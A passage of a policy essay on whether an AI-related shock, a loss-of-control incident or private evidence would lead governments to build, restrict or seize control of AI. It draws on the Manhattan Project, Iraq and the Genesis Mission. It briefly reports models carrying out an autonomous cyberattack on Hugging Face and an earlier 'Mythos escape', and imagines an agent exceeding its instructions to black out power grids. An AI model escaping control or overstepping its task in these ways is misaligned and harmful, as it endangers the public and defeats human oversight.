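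The first shock could also come from outside the usual list of AI dangers. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a panel at which Simon MacDougall, of the data company ZoomInfo, observed that the biggest event isn't always the one that drives new regulation. The panel discussed harm to children, for which society has little tolerance, and a loss of confidence in a bank. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within 48 hours in 2023, though AI played no part. A similar bank run started by an automated system's error would be sudden and easy to understand. Harm to children would be harder to attribute, because it may happen in private conversations with a chatbot and its causes are difficult to prove.

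### Can people explain every event away?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to waiting for a warning shot, arguing that people will recognize one only if somebody has already persuaded them of the danger. In one of their scenarios, an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients, but the news emerges one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators identify the AI system as the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. A related argument is that a warning shot, by definition, does little damage, so sceptics can always dismiss it as a bug that engineers have fixed.

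People explained the Hugging Face attack in incompatible ways, and Klonick identifies three. Admirers of the technology, including the head of Hugging Face, were impressed that the models had carried it out by themselves. People worried about human extinction took it as proof that governments should ban superintelligent AI. Many security experts thought OpenAI had simply built a bad test environment and switched off the safeguards. Klonick sides mostly with the experts and wants independent audits and liability rules, which would make sense even if the models were not very dangerous.

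Politicians took an interest despite the disagreement. The day after OpenAI's announcement, one House member from each party unveiled a bill that would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down. On August 3, according to Digital Spirits, leaders of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. The cavalry argument therefore seems too strong as a claim about attention. It is more convincing about legislation, which requires agreement on a remedy. In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) described AI as near the top of both parties' agendas but called a safety law before the November election unlikely.

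It is also unclear why the attack on Hugging Face drew so much attention when earlier attacks had not. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but Congress held only one hearing on it, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. The attacks on Mexican agencies did more measurable harm than the one on Hugging Face but drew less attention. Digital Spirits suggests that the source of the news may explain the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic stressed the importance of the July incidents, whereas Anthropic had described an earlier Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document.

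But there are other plausible explanations. The Mexican victims, like those of the Amoco Cadiz spill, were foreign, and distance may have mattered to Congress in both cases. OpenAI's models had also found and used a previously unknown software flaw, which made their attack more technically alarming. There are too few cases to separate these causes.

Distrust could make it harder to agree on what a shock means. People get their news from rival sources and doubt each other's experts, so an event that might once have united a country can become another partisan argument. AI adds a problem, because the companies that report its dangers also profit from looking powerful. Klonick writes of OpenAI's statement that "the apology doubles as an advertisement", though she doesn't suggest the company staged the attack. Still, people who distrust AI companies may want more control over them, as the attorneys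 general apparently did. Distrust seems more likely to divide people over the remedy than to stop them noticing the event.

### Can concern grow without a catastrophe?

Others who worry about AI reply that governments don't need a warning shot. They point out that concern has grown for more than fifteen years, and especially fast since the start of 2026. They also reject the comparison with oil spills and plane crashes, which politicians could wait for because their own lives were not at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill politicians along with everyone else, and the argument goes that once they understand this, they should treat AI as they would a possible war. As a precedent, governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

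Public concern can grow without a disaster. Axios reports that congressional offices of both parties have been receiving many calls from constituents about data centres. But many of these callers are presumably worried about construction near their homes, not about extinction. Leicht doubts that the groups who dislike AI want the same policy. Someone who fears losing a job wants companies to stop replacing workers with AI, and may not care if they keep developing stronger models internally.

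The argument about politicians' self-preservation works only if the politicians believe the warnings. In December, iDNES.cz reported that Trump did not share the fear of losing control of AI and that he said its development could not be held back. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", which may be good advice but is not evidence that they will act.

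A fast-rising indicator could partly take the place of an event, as COVID-19 case counts did. For example, CEPS cites AI agents' success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, which rose from 5 to 96 percent in about two years. But a test score can't go above 100 percent and means little to anyone who doesn't know the test, whereas case counts kept climbing and everyone understood that they stood for sick people. A monthly count of AI-assisted hacks of hospitals or banks would probably be more effective.

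### Six hypothetical events

The scores in this table are the author's own judgement of a typical version of each event. The details of an actual event could change any score.

| Event | Sudden | Rare | Harm or threat | Concentrated on a place or group | Officials and public learn together | Attributable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state announces a clear lead in AI | Partly | Yes | Threat | No | Yes | Yes |
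| Theft of a leading model | Partly | Yes | Threat | Yes | No | Late and disputed |
| AI-enabled attack with deaths | Yes | Yes | Harm | Yes | Yes | Attacker soon, AI's part perhaps late |
| Loss of control over a deployed system | Partly | Partly | Harm | Partly | Doubtful | Yes, but blame disputed |
| Mass layoffs | No | Partly | Harm | Partly | Nearly | Disputed |
| A laboratory claims to have automated AI research | Partly | Yes | Threat, disputed | No | Doubtful | Yes |

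The deadly attack fits the criteria best, but its effect on AI policy depends heavily on attribution. The Belfer Center paper that Casper co-wrote defines a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Such an attack would dominate the news whatever tools the attackers had used. If the public learned of AI's role within days, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) predicts heavy-handed rules, including export controls and restrictions on distributing models. If the public learned of it only after a year, the government would probably have already responded to the terrorists rather than the technology, much as it did after September 11. An AI-designed epidemic would fit the criteria less well than a bombing or an attack on a power grid, because it would spread gradually and its origin might remain in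 dispute.

The most important score for a stolen model is the score for whether officials and the public would learn of the theft at the same time. The thief has good reason to keep quiet. The company may not notice for months, and when it does, it will probably tell the security services first. They may prefer to keep the theft secret while they investigate. A laboratory that automates its own research would also know before anyone else. It could brief officials privately or reveal the news in a product announcement, and outsiders would have trouble checking the claim. Either event could greatly alarm a few senior officials while most of the public heard nothing or didn't understand why it mattered.

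A rival's announcement is easier to attribute because the rival wants the credit, and Washington would find a clear lead harder to dismiss than DeepSeek's R1. But a state with a large lead may not announce it. The Soviet Union gained prestige by letting the world hear Sputnik, whereas a government whose AI could break into its rivals' networks would lose much of that advantage by revealing it.

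## Can a state mobilize for AI without a public shock?

The United States began work on the atomic bomb without a public shock. President Franklin Roosevelt told his science adviser to speed up the work in October 1941, two months before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and very few people knew about it. The Manhattan Project is therefore the strongest counterexample to the idea that a government needs a focusing event before it mobilizes. But Roosevelt approved only research in October, and the huge sums came after Pearl Harbor.

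### From the Einstein letter to Roosevelt's approval

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee in the United States, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. In August 1939 he helped draft *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939), which described uranium as a possible new source of energy and warned that it might also make extremely powerful bombs. War broke out in Europe, and more than two months passed before Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter to Roosevelt. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), Roosevelt at first worried about finding the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day.

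Roosevelt set up a committee, which secured $6,000 in February 1940 for experiments by Szilard and Enrico Fermi. Fermi had seen "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. Universities did most of the research in those two years, and private foundations paid for most of it.

Vannevar Bush, a science administrator, gave the work a stronger organization. In June 1940, with France about to fall, he got Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee in less than ten minutes. Bush stopped scientists from publishing further articles on uranium. A year later Roosevelt put him in charge of a new office that reported directly to the president.

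Bush still had no good evidence that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences disappointed him in the summer of 1941. In the first, the reviewers expected no bomb before 1945, and in the second, they could promise no immediate applications. Days later he received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee, a secret group of scientists. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years.

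Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9. The president told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to start production without asking again.

The British MAUD report persuaded Vannevar Bush because it was specific, but the American review that had disappointed him was more accurate about when a bomb would be ready. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, four years after the MAUD draft. Officials who act on secret expert advice may choose the report that gives them a course of action, even if another is more accurate.

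### What replaced the public event?

The evidence that reached Roosevelt passes only three of the six tests. It was rare, it pointed to possible harm, and the threat could be attributed, since everyone involved had Germany in mind. It fails the other three because it built up over two years, threatened no particular place, and was secret.

A public event persuades many people at once that a problem is real. Bush had to persuade only a few people, and Roosevelt could create committees and offices by executive order. Secrecy also had a military purpose, because publicity would have alerted Germany.

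The war in Europe created the urgency. Vannevar Bush got his first committee as France was falling, and his more powerful office six days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The fall of France and the invasion were very public shocks, though neither had anything to do with uranium.

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped motivate the Manhattan Project, but the fear was mistaken. Gosling writes that Germany made little progress toward a weapon during the war, and that the Allies did not discover this until 1944. After Sputnik, secret information had the opposite effect, as U-2 photographs gave Eisenhower reason to stay calm. Secret evidence can therefore start a programme or prevent one, and outsiders can't correct it if it is wrong.

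Kingdon's three streams fit this history well. The threat of a German bomb was the problem, the MAUD report was the proposal, and the war created the political conditions. Bush was the policy entrepreneur who joined them. Birkland's fifth test assumes that the public takes part, but Kingdon's account doesn't require this.

But secret expert evidence was rarely enough by itself. Gosling also describes wartime fission research in France, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan, but only the United States produced a bomb before the war ended. The German occupation ended the French work, and Britain lacked the resources to go on alone. Soviet spies had been reporting on the British and American work for years, but Stalin put his own programme on an emergency footing only in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima had made the American achievement public.

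### What did Pearl Harbor change?

A month before Pearl Harbor, a third Academy review estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt did not reply until January 19, 1942, when the country was at war. In his note approving the report, he told Bush to keep it in his own safe.

| Date | Decision | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | Roosevelt sets up the Uranium Committee | None yet |
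| February 1940 | The government buys materials for experiments | $6,000 |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt orders faster research and a study of costs | No fixed sum |
| December 18, 1941 | Bush's organization funds one method of separating uranium | $400,000 |
| December 28, 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | $500 million, later more than $2 billion |

The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* argues that "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project." It calls the December 1942 approval almost inevitable after so many smaller commitments. This argument has some merit, since by January 1942 Bush had an organization, access to the president and the army's agreement in principle to help.

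But "almost inevitable" relies too much on hindsight. Spending $6,000 on graphite and uranium didn't commit anybody to spending $500 million, and Bush could reasonably have accepted the second Academy review and kept the work small. Many research committees never lead to anything larger, and historians have less reason to write about them.

Without Pearl Harbor, the atomic bomb project would probably have continued, but more slowly. Roosevelt had already said he could find the money. In peacetime, though, he would have had to explain to a Congress still divided over entering the war why he was diverting so many engineers and so much material. After December 1941, Congress voted enormous military budgets, and most members did not know that some of the money was going to the bomb.

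The Manhattan Project shows that a state can mobilize for a technology without a public shock about that technology, but not that it can mobilize without any shock. Pearl Harbor had nothing to do with uranium, but it made Congress and industry willing to pay for almost any promising weapon. A war over Taiwan could have the same effect on AI even if AI had no part in starting it, so someone watching only for AI incidents would miss this possibility.

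### Could private evidence lead to an AI programme?

Private persuasion works when a few officials trust their informants, fear a rival, and control enough money and authority to act. The fifth test then fails because officials deliberately keep the evidence from the public.

American officials now have a regular way to learn about AI capabilities before others do. President Trump's June 2, 2026, order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that developers may voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before other partners see them. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days, according to Washington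 Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

An alarming result could serve the same role as Britain's MAUD report, but only if it gave officials something to build. The MAUD report gave a quantity, a method and a date, whereas "This model can break into power companies" is a warning. An AI equivalent might estimate how much computing power a decisive system needs and how soon a rival could have it. The new tests cover only cyberattacks, so they are more likely to produce warnings than estimates of this kind.

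Private ownership makes a secret programme harder but not impossible. Private foundations funded most of the early uranium research, and the chemical company DuPont designed and built plants for the Manhattan Project. But the physicists needed the government, because nobody else would pay for a plant to make bomb material. The leading AI companies, by contrast, have their own data centres, investors and customers. A president who learned something frightening would need these companies' cooperation or a legal power to compel them, and thousands of employees might notice the use of either.

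Bush could keep uranium research out of the journals, but much AI research is already public and anyone can download many of the models. Stopping publication can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. If a leading AI company stopped releasing models today, its customers would notice within weeks.

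A small group could plan an AI programme in secret, and perhaps sign the first contracts, but it probably couldn't hide a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project for three years. It might not need to, because a government can expand its role openly while most people are paying attention to something else.

### The Genesis Mission and the gradual route

On the gradual route, officials take separate steps, each for its own reason, without ever making a single decision to mobilize. They fund research, sign contracts, set conditions on what the government buys, and claim new legal powers. The next table sorts the main federal steps by the reason officials gave.

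| Measure | Date | What it added | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order revoking Biden's AI policies | January 2025 | Fewer federal rules | General rivalry |
| Orders on data centres and exports | July 2025 | Faster permits and help for exporters | General rivalry |
| Order on "woke AI" | July 2025 | Conditions on the language models agencies may buy | Political neutrality |
| Genesis Mission | November 2025 | A federal computing platform and research grants | General rivalry |
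| Order against state AI laws | December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and conditions on their funding | Rivalry and the burden of regulation |
| Order on frontier models | June 2026 | Classified tests and early access for the government | New capabilities |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | A policy committee, with a report due in February | Mainly rivalry |
| Justice Department task force | November 2026 | Coordinated prosecutions | Misuse in general |

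Only the June order was mainly a response to a new AI capability. Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* calls the new frontier models the order's catalyst. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the order's explanation that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations". The order responded to an event, the arrival of Mythos, and also created an indicator, although the public won't see the scores. The other measures mostly rest on the kind of argument that Schiff found in earlier federal documents. The government's AI website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that the country is in a race and intends to win it.

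The Genesis Mission is the largest of these steps. The order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It cites a race for global dominance in AI, but no incident or measurement. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data with commercial computing, train AI models for science, and list at least 20 problems for them to work on. The department must also write standard contracts for companies and rules for vetting the people who use the system.

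The order provided no money. It says seven times that the order itself or particular instructions in it are subject to available appropriations. When Trump signed it, Scientific American noted that it set no defined budget and that federal agencies had been cutting research grants heavily.

A year later the programme was under way but modest. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the department chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. In October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to twelve larger projects, averaging about $13 million each. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists work on fusion, geothermal energy, rare-earth metals and RNA. These projects use AI for scientific research and would not give the government a leading general-purpose model of its own.

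About 15 agencies have together committed the more than $5 billion often cited for Genesis, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to models. It is unclear how much of the agencies' money is new. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) notes reports that the office of Darío Gil, who runs the programme, was diverting other research funds to it. Gil disputes those reports.

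Congress has been the main limit. FedScoop reports that both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, though the two figures may not cover quite the same activities. In late November the department was still running on temporary funding due to expire on December 11. Gil said his programme could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

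Genesis therefore differs greatly from the Manhattan Project, which cost more than $30 billion at today's prices and had one goal that its engineers could test. Genesis aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which will be hard to measure, and Gil and the laboratory directors have declined to judge it by a single moonshot. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In this case, the comparison at least makes a programme of research grants sound like a crash programme. Genesis is at the third step of the scale and doesn't amount to state AI mobilization.

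### China's steadier planning

China has followed the gradual route for longer. The targets in its 2017 plan gave officials regular dates to review progress. The state started a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and added rounds in 2019 and 2024, the last worth 344 billion yuan. In August 2025 the State Council published an "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

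China's leaders justify these policies mainly by economic growth, technological self-reliance and rivalry, but events still matter. The American chip restrictions of October 2022 gave Beijing a strong reason to put more money into chips. Its state chip fund was already eight years old, so the government could respond without first agreeing on a new programme.

Regular plans don't guarantee smooth policy. Officials who depend on meeting a target have reason to hide bad news, so problems may build up until the leadership has to correct them suddenly. China also shows that persistence can lead to a large state role without a crash programme, though private companies, including DeepSeek, still build most of the country's leading models.

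### Does a build-up prevent a jump or prepare for one?

Punctuated equilibrium theory gives reasons to expect either outcome. In the threshold example, small yearly concessions postponed the correction. Genesis may postpone a larger mobilization in the same way. A year after the congressional commission on China proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, the president launched Genesis, a science programme that was also compared to the Manhattan Project. Anyone who now asks Congress for a project on that scale will have to explain why Genesis, which Congress has already been asked to fund, is not enough.

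But small programmes can also make rapid expansion possible later. Vannevar Bush's organization existed before the United States entered the Second World War, NASA before Apollo, and BARDA before Operation Warp Speed. The Energy Department is now acquiring shared computing systems, security procedures and contracts with AI companies. If Congress became alarmed, it could give the department money much faster than it could create a new agency.

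In *Import AI 473*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a RAND strategy to prepare the government for such a moment by spending money now to keep the country's options open. The government would track computing power at home and abroad, develop regulatory expertise and write "break-glass plans" for a crisis. Such plans would be ready proposals in Kingdon's sense, and after the first major shock the government could adopt one before its critics had organized. Anthropic would be among the companies most affected.

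The two effects can occur together, because one concerns the likelihood of a jump and the other its size and speed. A build-up can make a jump less likely in any given year but larger when it comes. A concession also relieves only the pressure it addresses. Grants for fusion research may satisfy people who worry about competition with China, but they do nothing for a bank that fears an AI-assisted break-in.

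The Mythos ban of June 2026 was a small test of whether a concession could relieve pressure. Shortly before the ban, Trump had signed an order as a concession to people worried about the model, but it explicitly ruled out licences and approval before release. The concession clearly hadn't relieved enough pressure, although the test wasn't entirely fair, because agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary process and hadn't yet put it in place. The episode also makes it harder to predict state action from formal powers alone, since the administration found a way to stop a model even though its own order ruled out requiring approval.

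The details of the next measures should help show which effect is stronger. If Congress renews Genesis each year at about the same level and adds no powers, the programme is probably absorbing demands for something bigger. Emergency hiring rules, first claim on private data centres, or a reserve fund that the president can spend without a new vote would suggest the other effect is stronger, because the government would have little use for such powers in awarding research grants but would need them quickly in a crash programme.

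## When a shock opens a window, what decides whether the state builds, restricts or takes control?

After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article, starts from the same attack but argues that companies should devote at least 75 percent of their computing power to customers and researchers. It also wants President Trump to aim the Genesis Mission at curing cancer before he leaves office, although the attack had nothing to do with cancer. An event can convince officials that something is wrong without establishing what they should do about it, so people who already favor a remedy compete to present it as the right response.

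### One blackout, five remedies

Suppose in 2027 a company hires an AI agent to test its network. The agent goes far beyond its instructions, gets into the control systems of several power companies, and cuts off electricity in parts of Michigan, Ohio and Ontario for four days. About fifty people die. Within a week, investigators identify the agent and the American company that built its model. This event would pass all six tests, and advocates of at least five different responses could cite it in support.

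| Response | The argument from the blackout | Who would press for it | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state AI project | An American agent did this by accident, so a Chinese one could do it on purpose. The country needs the best AI first. | Members of Congress worried about China, the Energy Department, companies hoping for contracts | 3 or 4 |
| A pause or ban | Nobody can reliably control these systems, so companies should stop making stronger ones. | Campaigners, some members of Congress, some AI researchers | 2 |
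| Nationalization | No private company should own something that can switch off a power grid. | Parts of the left, possibly some security officials | 4 |
| An international agreement | The blackout crossed a border, and the next one could start anywhere. | Canada, other allies, AI safety institutes | 2, if it is binding |
| Better cyber defence | The power companies had weak security, and human hackers could have done the same. | Power companies, security firms, most AI companies | 2 or 3 |

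Small changes in the facts would help some of these groups more than others. If the agent had run on a Chinese model, the case for a state project would be stronger, and the US government would probably be less willing to negotiate. If the American company had ignored warnings, people would be more willing to take its models away.

Better cyber defence would probably come first whatever the details of the shock, because agencies can start on it without a new law and hardly anyone opposes it. The measures that would accompany it are much harder to predict.

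### Which proposals are ready?

The best-known plan for a state project comes from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, the commission defines AGI as systems that match or beat human abilities in all cognitive domains.

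The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating, which moves an order ahead of those from other customers. Companies would still do the work, so the plan resembles Operation Warp Speed more than the Manhattan Project it was named after. It belongs at the third step, with some compulsion.

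In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a freelance journalist called the commission's evidence "threadbare". If China wasn't racing to build AGI, an American crash programme could start the race the commission feared losing. The historian Adam Tooze objects to the Manhattan Project analogy for a different reason, pointing out that the project was a model of state-led, technocratic policy, which the Trump administration strongly opposes.

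Congress didn't take up the proposal even after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, although Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China. A rival, a written plan and some bipartisan agreement were evidently not enough without a president who wanted the programme.

The commission has since emphasized other technologies. In 2025 it urged Congress to start a large quantum initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The commission's 30 recommendations of November 18, 2026, focused on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia.

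Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open models that included a narrower plan to build. It found that American businesses already use these models widely and that no American model competes at the same price and performance. The first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone carriers kept buying after a House committee warned against it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions. The proposal would fit very well if a Chinese model caused a blackout, but rather badly if an American model did.

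Calls for restriction are common but often lack detail. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, not to an accident. He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. An achievement by an American company again looked more like a hazard than a challenge. To turn Ansari's demand into law, Congress would have to define what companies must stop doing and decide how inspectors could tell whether they had stopped.

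Plans for agreement between states are more developed on paper. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty that would apply above a threshold of computing power. Developers above it would undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt their work if the risks were unacceptable. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, starts with shared principles and leaves urgent problems to separate protocols, including one on public safety and security. The Future Society (2026) reports on expert discussions about how to measure and enforce "red lines", limits that no AI system or developer may cross. Any of these plans would need Washington and Beijing, which have so far agreed on a channel for discussing incidents.

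Nationalization is the easiest option to put in a slogan, but the least prepared. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" shouldn't control. Ackerman wrote a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, because so many readers thought he wanted to rescue the companies' investors. That misunderstanding is natural, since governments often take over failing companies. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, using a power that Congress had created less than six weeks earlier. No comparable law covers AI companies. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them.

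Cyber defence is the best prepared of the five. Agencies, budgets and contractors for it already exist. Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to plan the country's defence against major cyberattacks, and *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) tracks the commission's proposals and lists ten priorities for the next administration.

### How a faction used September 11 to invade Iraq

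The Iraq War shows how loosely a response can be connected to the event that made it possible. In January 1998 the Project for the New American Century, a think tank, published a letter urging President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein. Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz were among the signers. Later that year Congress made regime change in Iraq official policy, though it didn't authorize an invasion. George W. Bush then campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy. When he took office, the advocates of war were one faction among several, but Rumsfeld was defense secretary and Wolfowitz his deputy.

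The September 11 attacks left American officials afraid of a worse attack with chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, but it had made such weapons in the past and had been keeping inspectors out. Advocates of war could therefore present an old proposal as a way to prevent the next attack. The United States invaded in March 2003, eighteen months after the attacks, and found no stockpiles of these weapons.

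AI factions could argue in the same way. After the blackout, supporters of a state project would need to show only that it revealed what a hostile AI could do, not that China had caused it. People worried about losing control of AI could use an attack by criminals to argue for limits on every powerful model, even though the attackers had been in control of their AI throughout.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. The advocates of war held high office, and the president already had an army. A state AI programme would need new money from Congress and help from private companies. Access to power matters more than the quality of a plan. Before the invasion, the State Department's Future of Iraq Project produced more than a thousand pages on how to run the country afterwards, and the Pentagon largely ignored them.

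Public opinion also differs between Iraq and AI. Gallup found that 52 percent of Americans already favoured sending troops to remove Saddam in February 2001, and 74 percent did by that November. This is evidence against the view, sometimes expressed, that the war was a project of the political elite that the public accepted later. On AI, the public and the administration seem to want different things. Townhall cites a September 2026 poll in which most respondents, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development, while the administration mostly talks about winning a race. A shock could strengthen both public support for a halt and the administration's commitment to the race.

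Iraq is also a single case, and people remember it because the faction won. It shows that officials can redirect the response to a shock, but not how often they succeed.

### Four factors from Chatham House

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, identifies four factors that affect whether a crisis could lead countries to govern AI together.

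1. Framing: people must see the event as a shared danger and not an isolated failure.
2. Legitimate authority: somebody must be able to decide quickly, and others must accept their right to do so.
3. Existing pathways: laws, forums or emergency procedures must be available, because crises speed up their use but rarely create them.
4. Aligned incentives: enough of the people involved must gain from the reform to keep it going after the emergency.

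The paper compares three crises. One is the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which attackers exploited a known flaw to spread software that encrypted files for ransom. The software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted about a third of the hospital and other trusts in England's National Health Service. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

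| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | A common danger that experts could explain | A global attack with no particular target | Disputed origin and politicized expertise |
| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries with emergency powers | Britain's new cyber security centre, trusted for its skill | A World Health Organization without power to enforce |
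| Pathways | Regulators, central banks and the G20 | Good within Britain, few between countries | Weak |
| Incentives | All major economies suffered at once | Companies and officials both wanted to stop the spread | Governments competed for vaccines and blamed each other |
| Result | Stricter bank rules and a new international monitoring body | Reforms in Britain, little international change | Mostly separate national responses |

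Chatham House concludes that broad agreement is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers about equally and occurs in a field where experts already have authority. The evidence for this is thin, since three cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors. The response to the financial crisis is also a doubtful success, as the paper partly admits, because poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

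Chatham House's factors concern international governance, so they need some changes before they can help predict a national AI programme. A president could supply the authority, but Congress would still control most of the money. The useful pathways would be contracting offices and powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, rather than international forums. Only domestic actors would need aligned incentives, but they would have to include the leading AI companies.

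Treaties and national programmes differ most in the framing that helps them. Shared harm helps a treaty, whereas harm that falls on one country, or that people blame on a rival, helps a national programme. The clearest example is COVID-19, which is the paper's main case of failed cooperation but also led the United States to launch Operation Warp Speed. An AI disaster that ruined the chances of a treaty with China could therefore be the kind that persuades Washington to build.

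### How the parties divide over remedies

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how three states passed AI laws. Members of both parties were worried about AI, and 73 percent of all the legislators surveyed called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Overall, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Support for funding AI research was also similar in both parties.

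Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what government itself should do. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more AI staff and expertise. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, but only 38 percent of Republicans did. On military use of autonomous weapons, 65 percent of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

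The cases show how sponsors avoided such disputes. In Idaho, a Republican wanted to regulate software that estimates whether a defendant should go free before trial. When opponents rejected the claim that the software was racially biased, he dropped the requirement that it be free of bias and asked only for transparency about how it worked. The legislature unanimously passed the bill, which the bail industry had helped draft because the software threatened its business. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance passed on a party-line vote after civil rights groups and insurers took opposite sides. A year later, some of the Republicans who had opposed it backed a bill limiting the use of facial recognition by schools as well as police.

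Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", choosing the policy field where an issue will meet the least resistance. After the blackout, a sponsor who presented the problem as corporate secrecy could probably win votes from both parties for compulsory reporting. A plan to pay companies for research would also be fairly easy to sell. A large new federal laboratory would be harder to sell, and nationalization harder still. If these preferences have lasted, they favour a state project that works through private companies.

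The early agreement between the parties on AI may not have lasted. The evidence for it is also limited. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited to the survey took part, they answered before ChatGPT existed, and the case studies cover only bills that passed. Since then, Republican attorneys general have pursued OpenAI while a Republican administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, so the sharpest disagreement may now be among Republicans. The early agreement was also partly superficial. Illinois legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI assessed their video interviews, but some Republicans objected two years later when Democrats wanted data on applicants' race.

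The kind of harm matters as well as the remedy. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes research in which public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress when people discussed economics, but not when they discussed ethics. A blackout that closed factories would therefore be more likely to influence Congress than a scandal about biased software.

### Preparing proposals before a crisis

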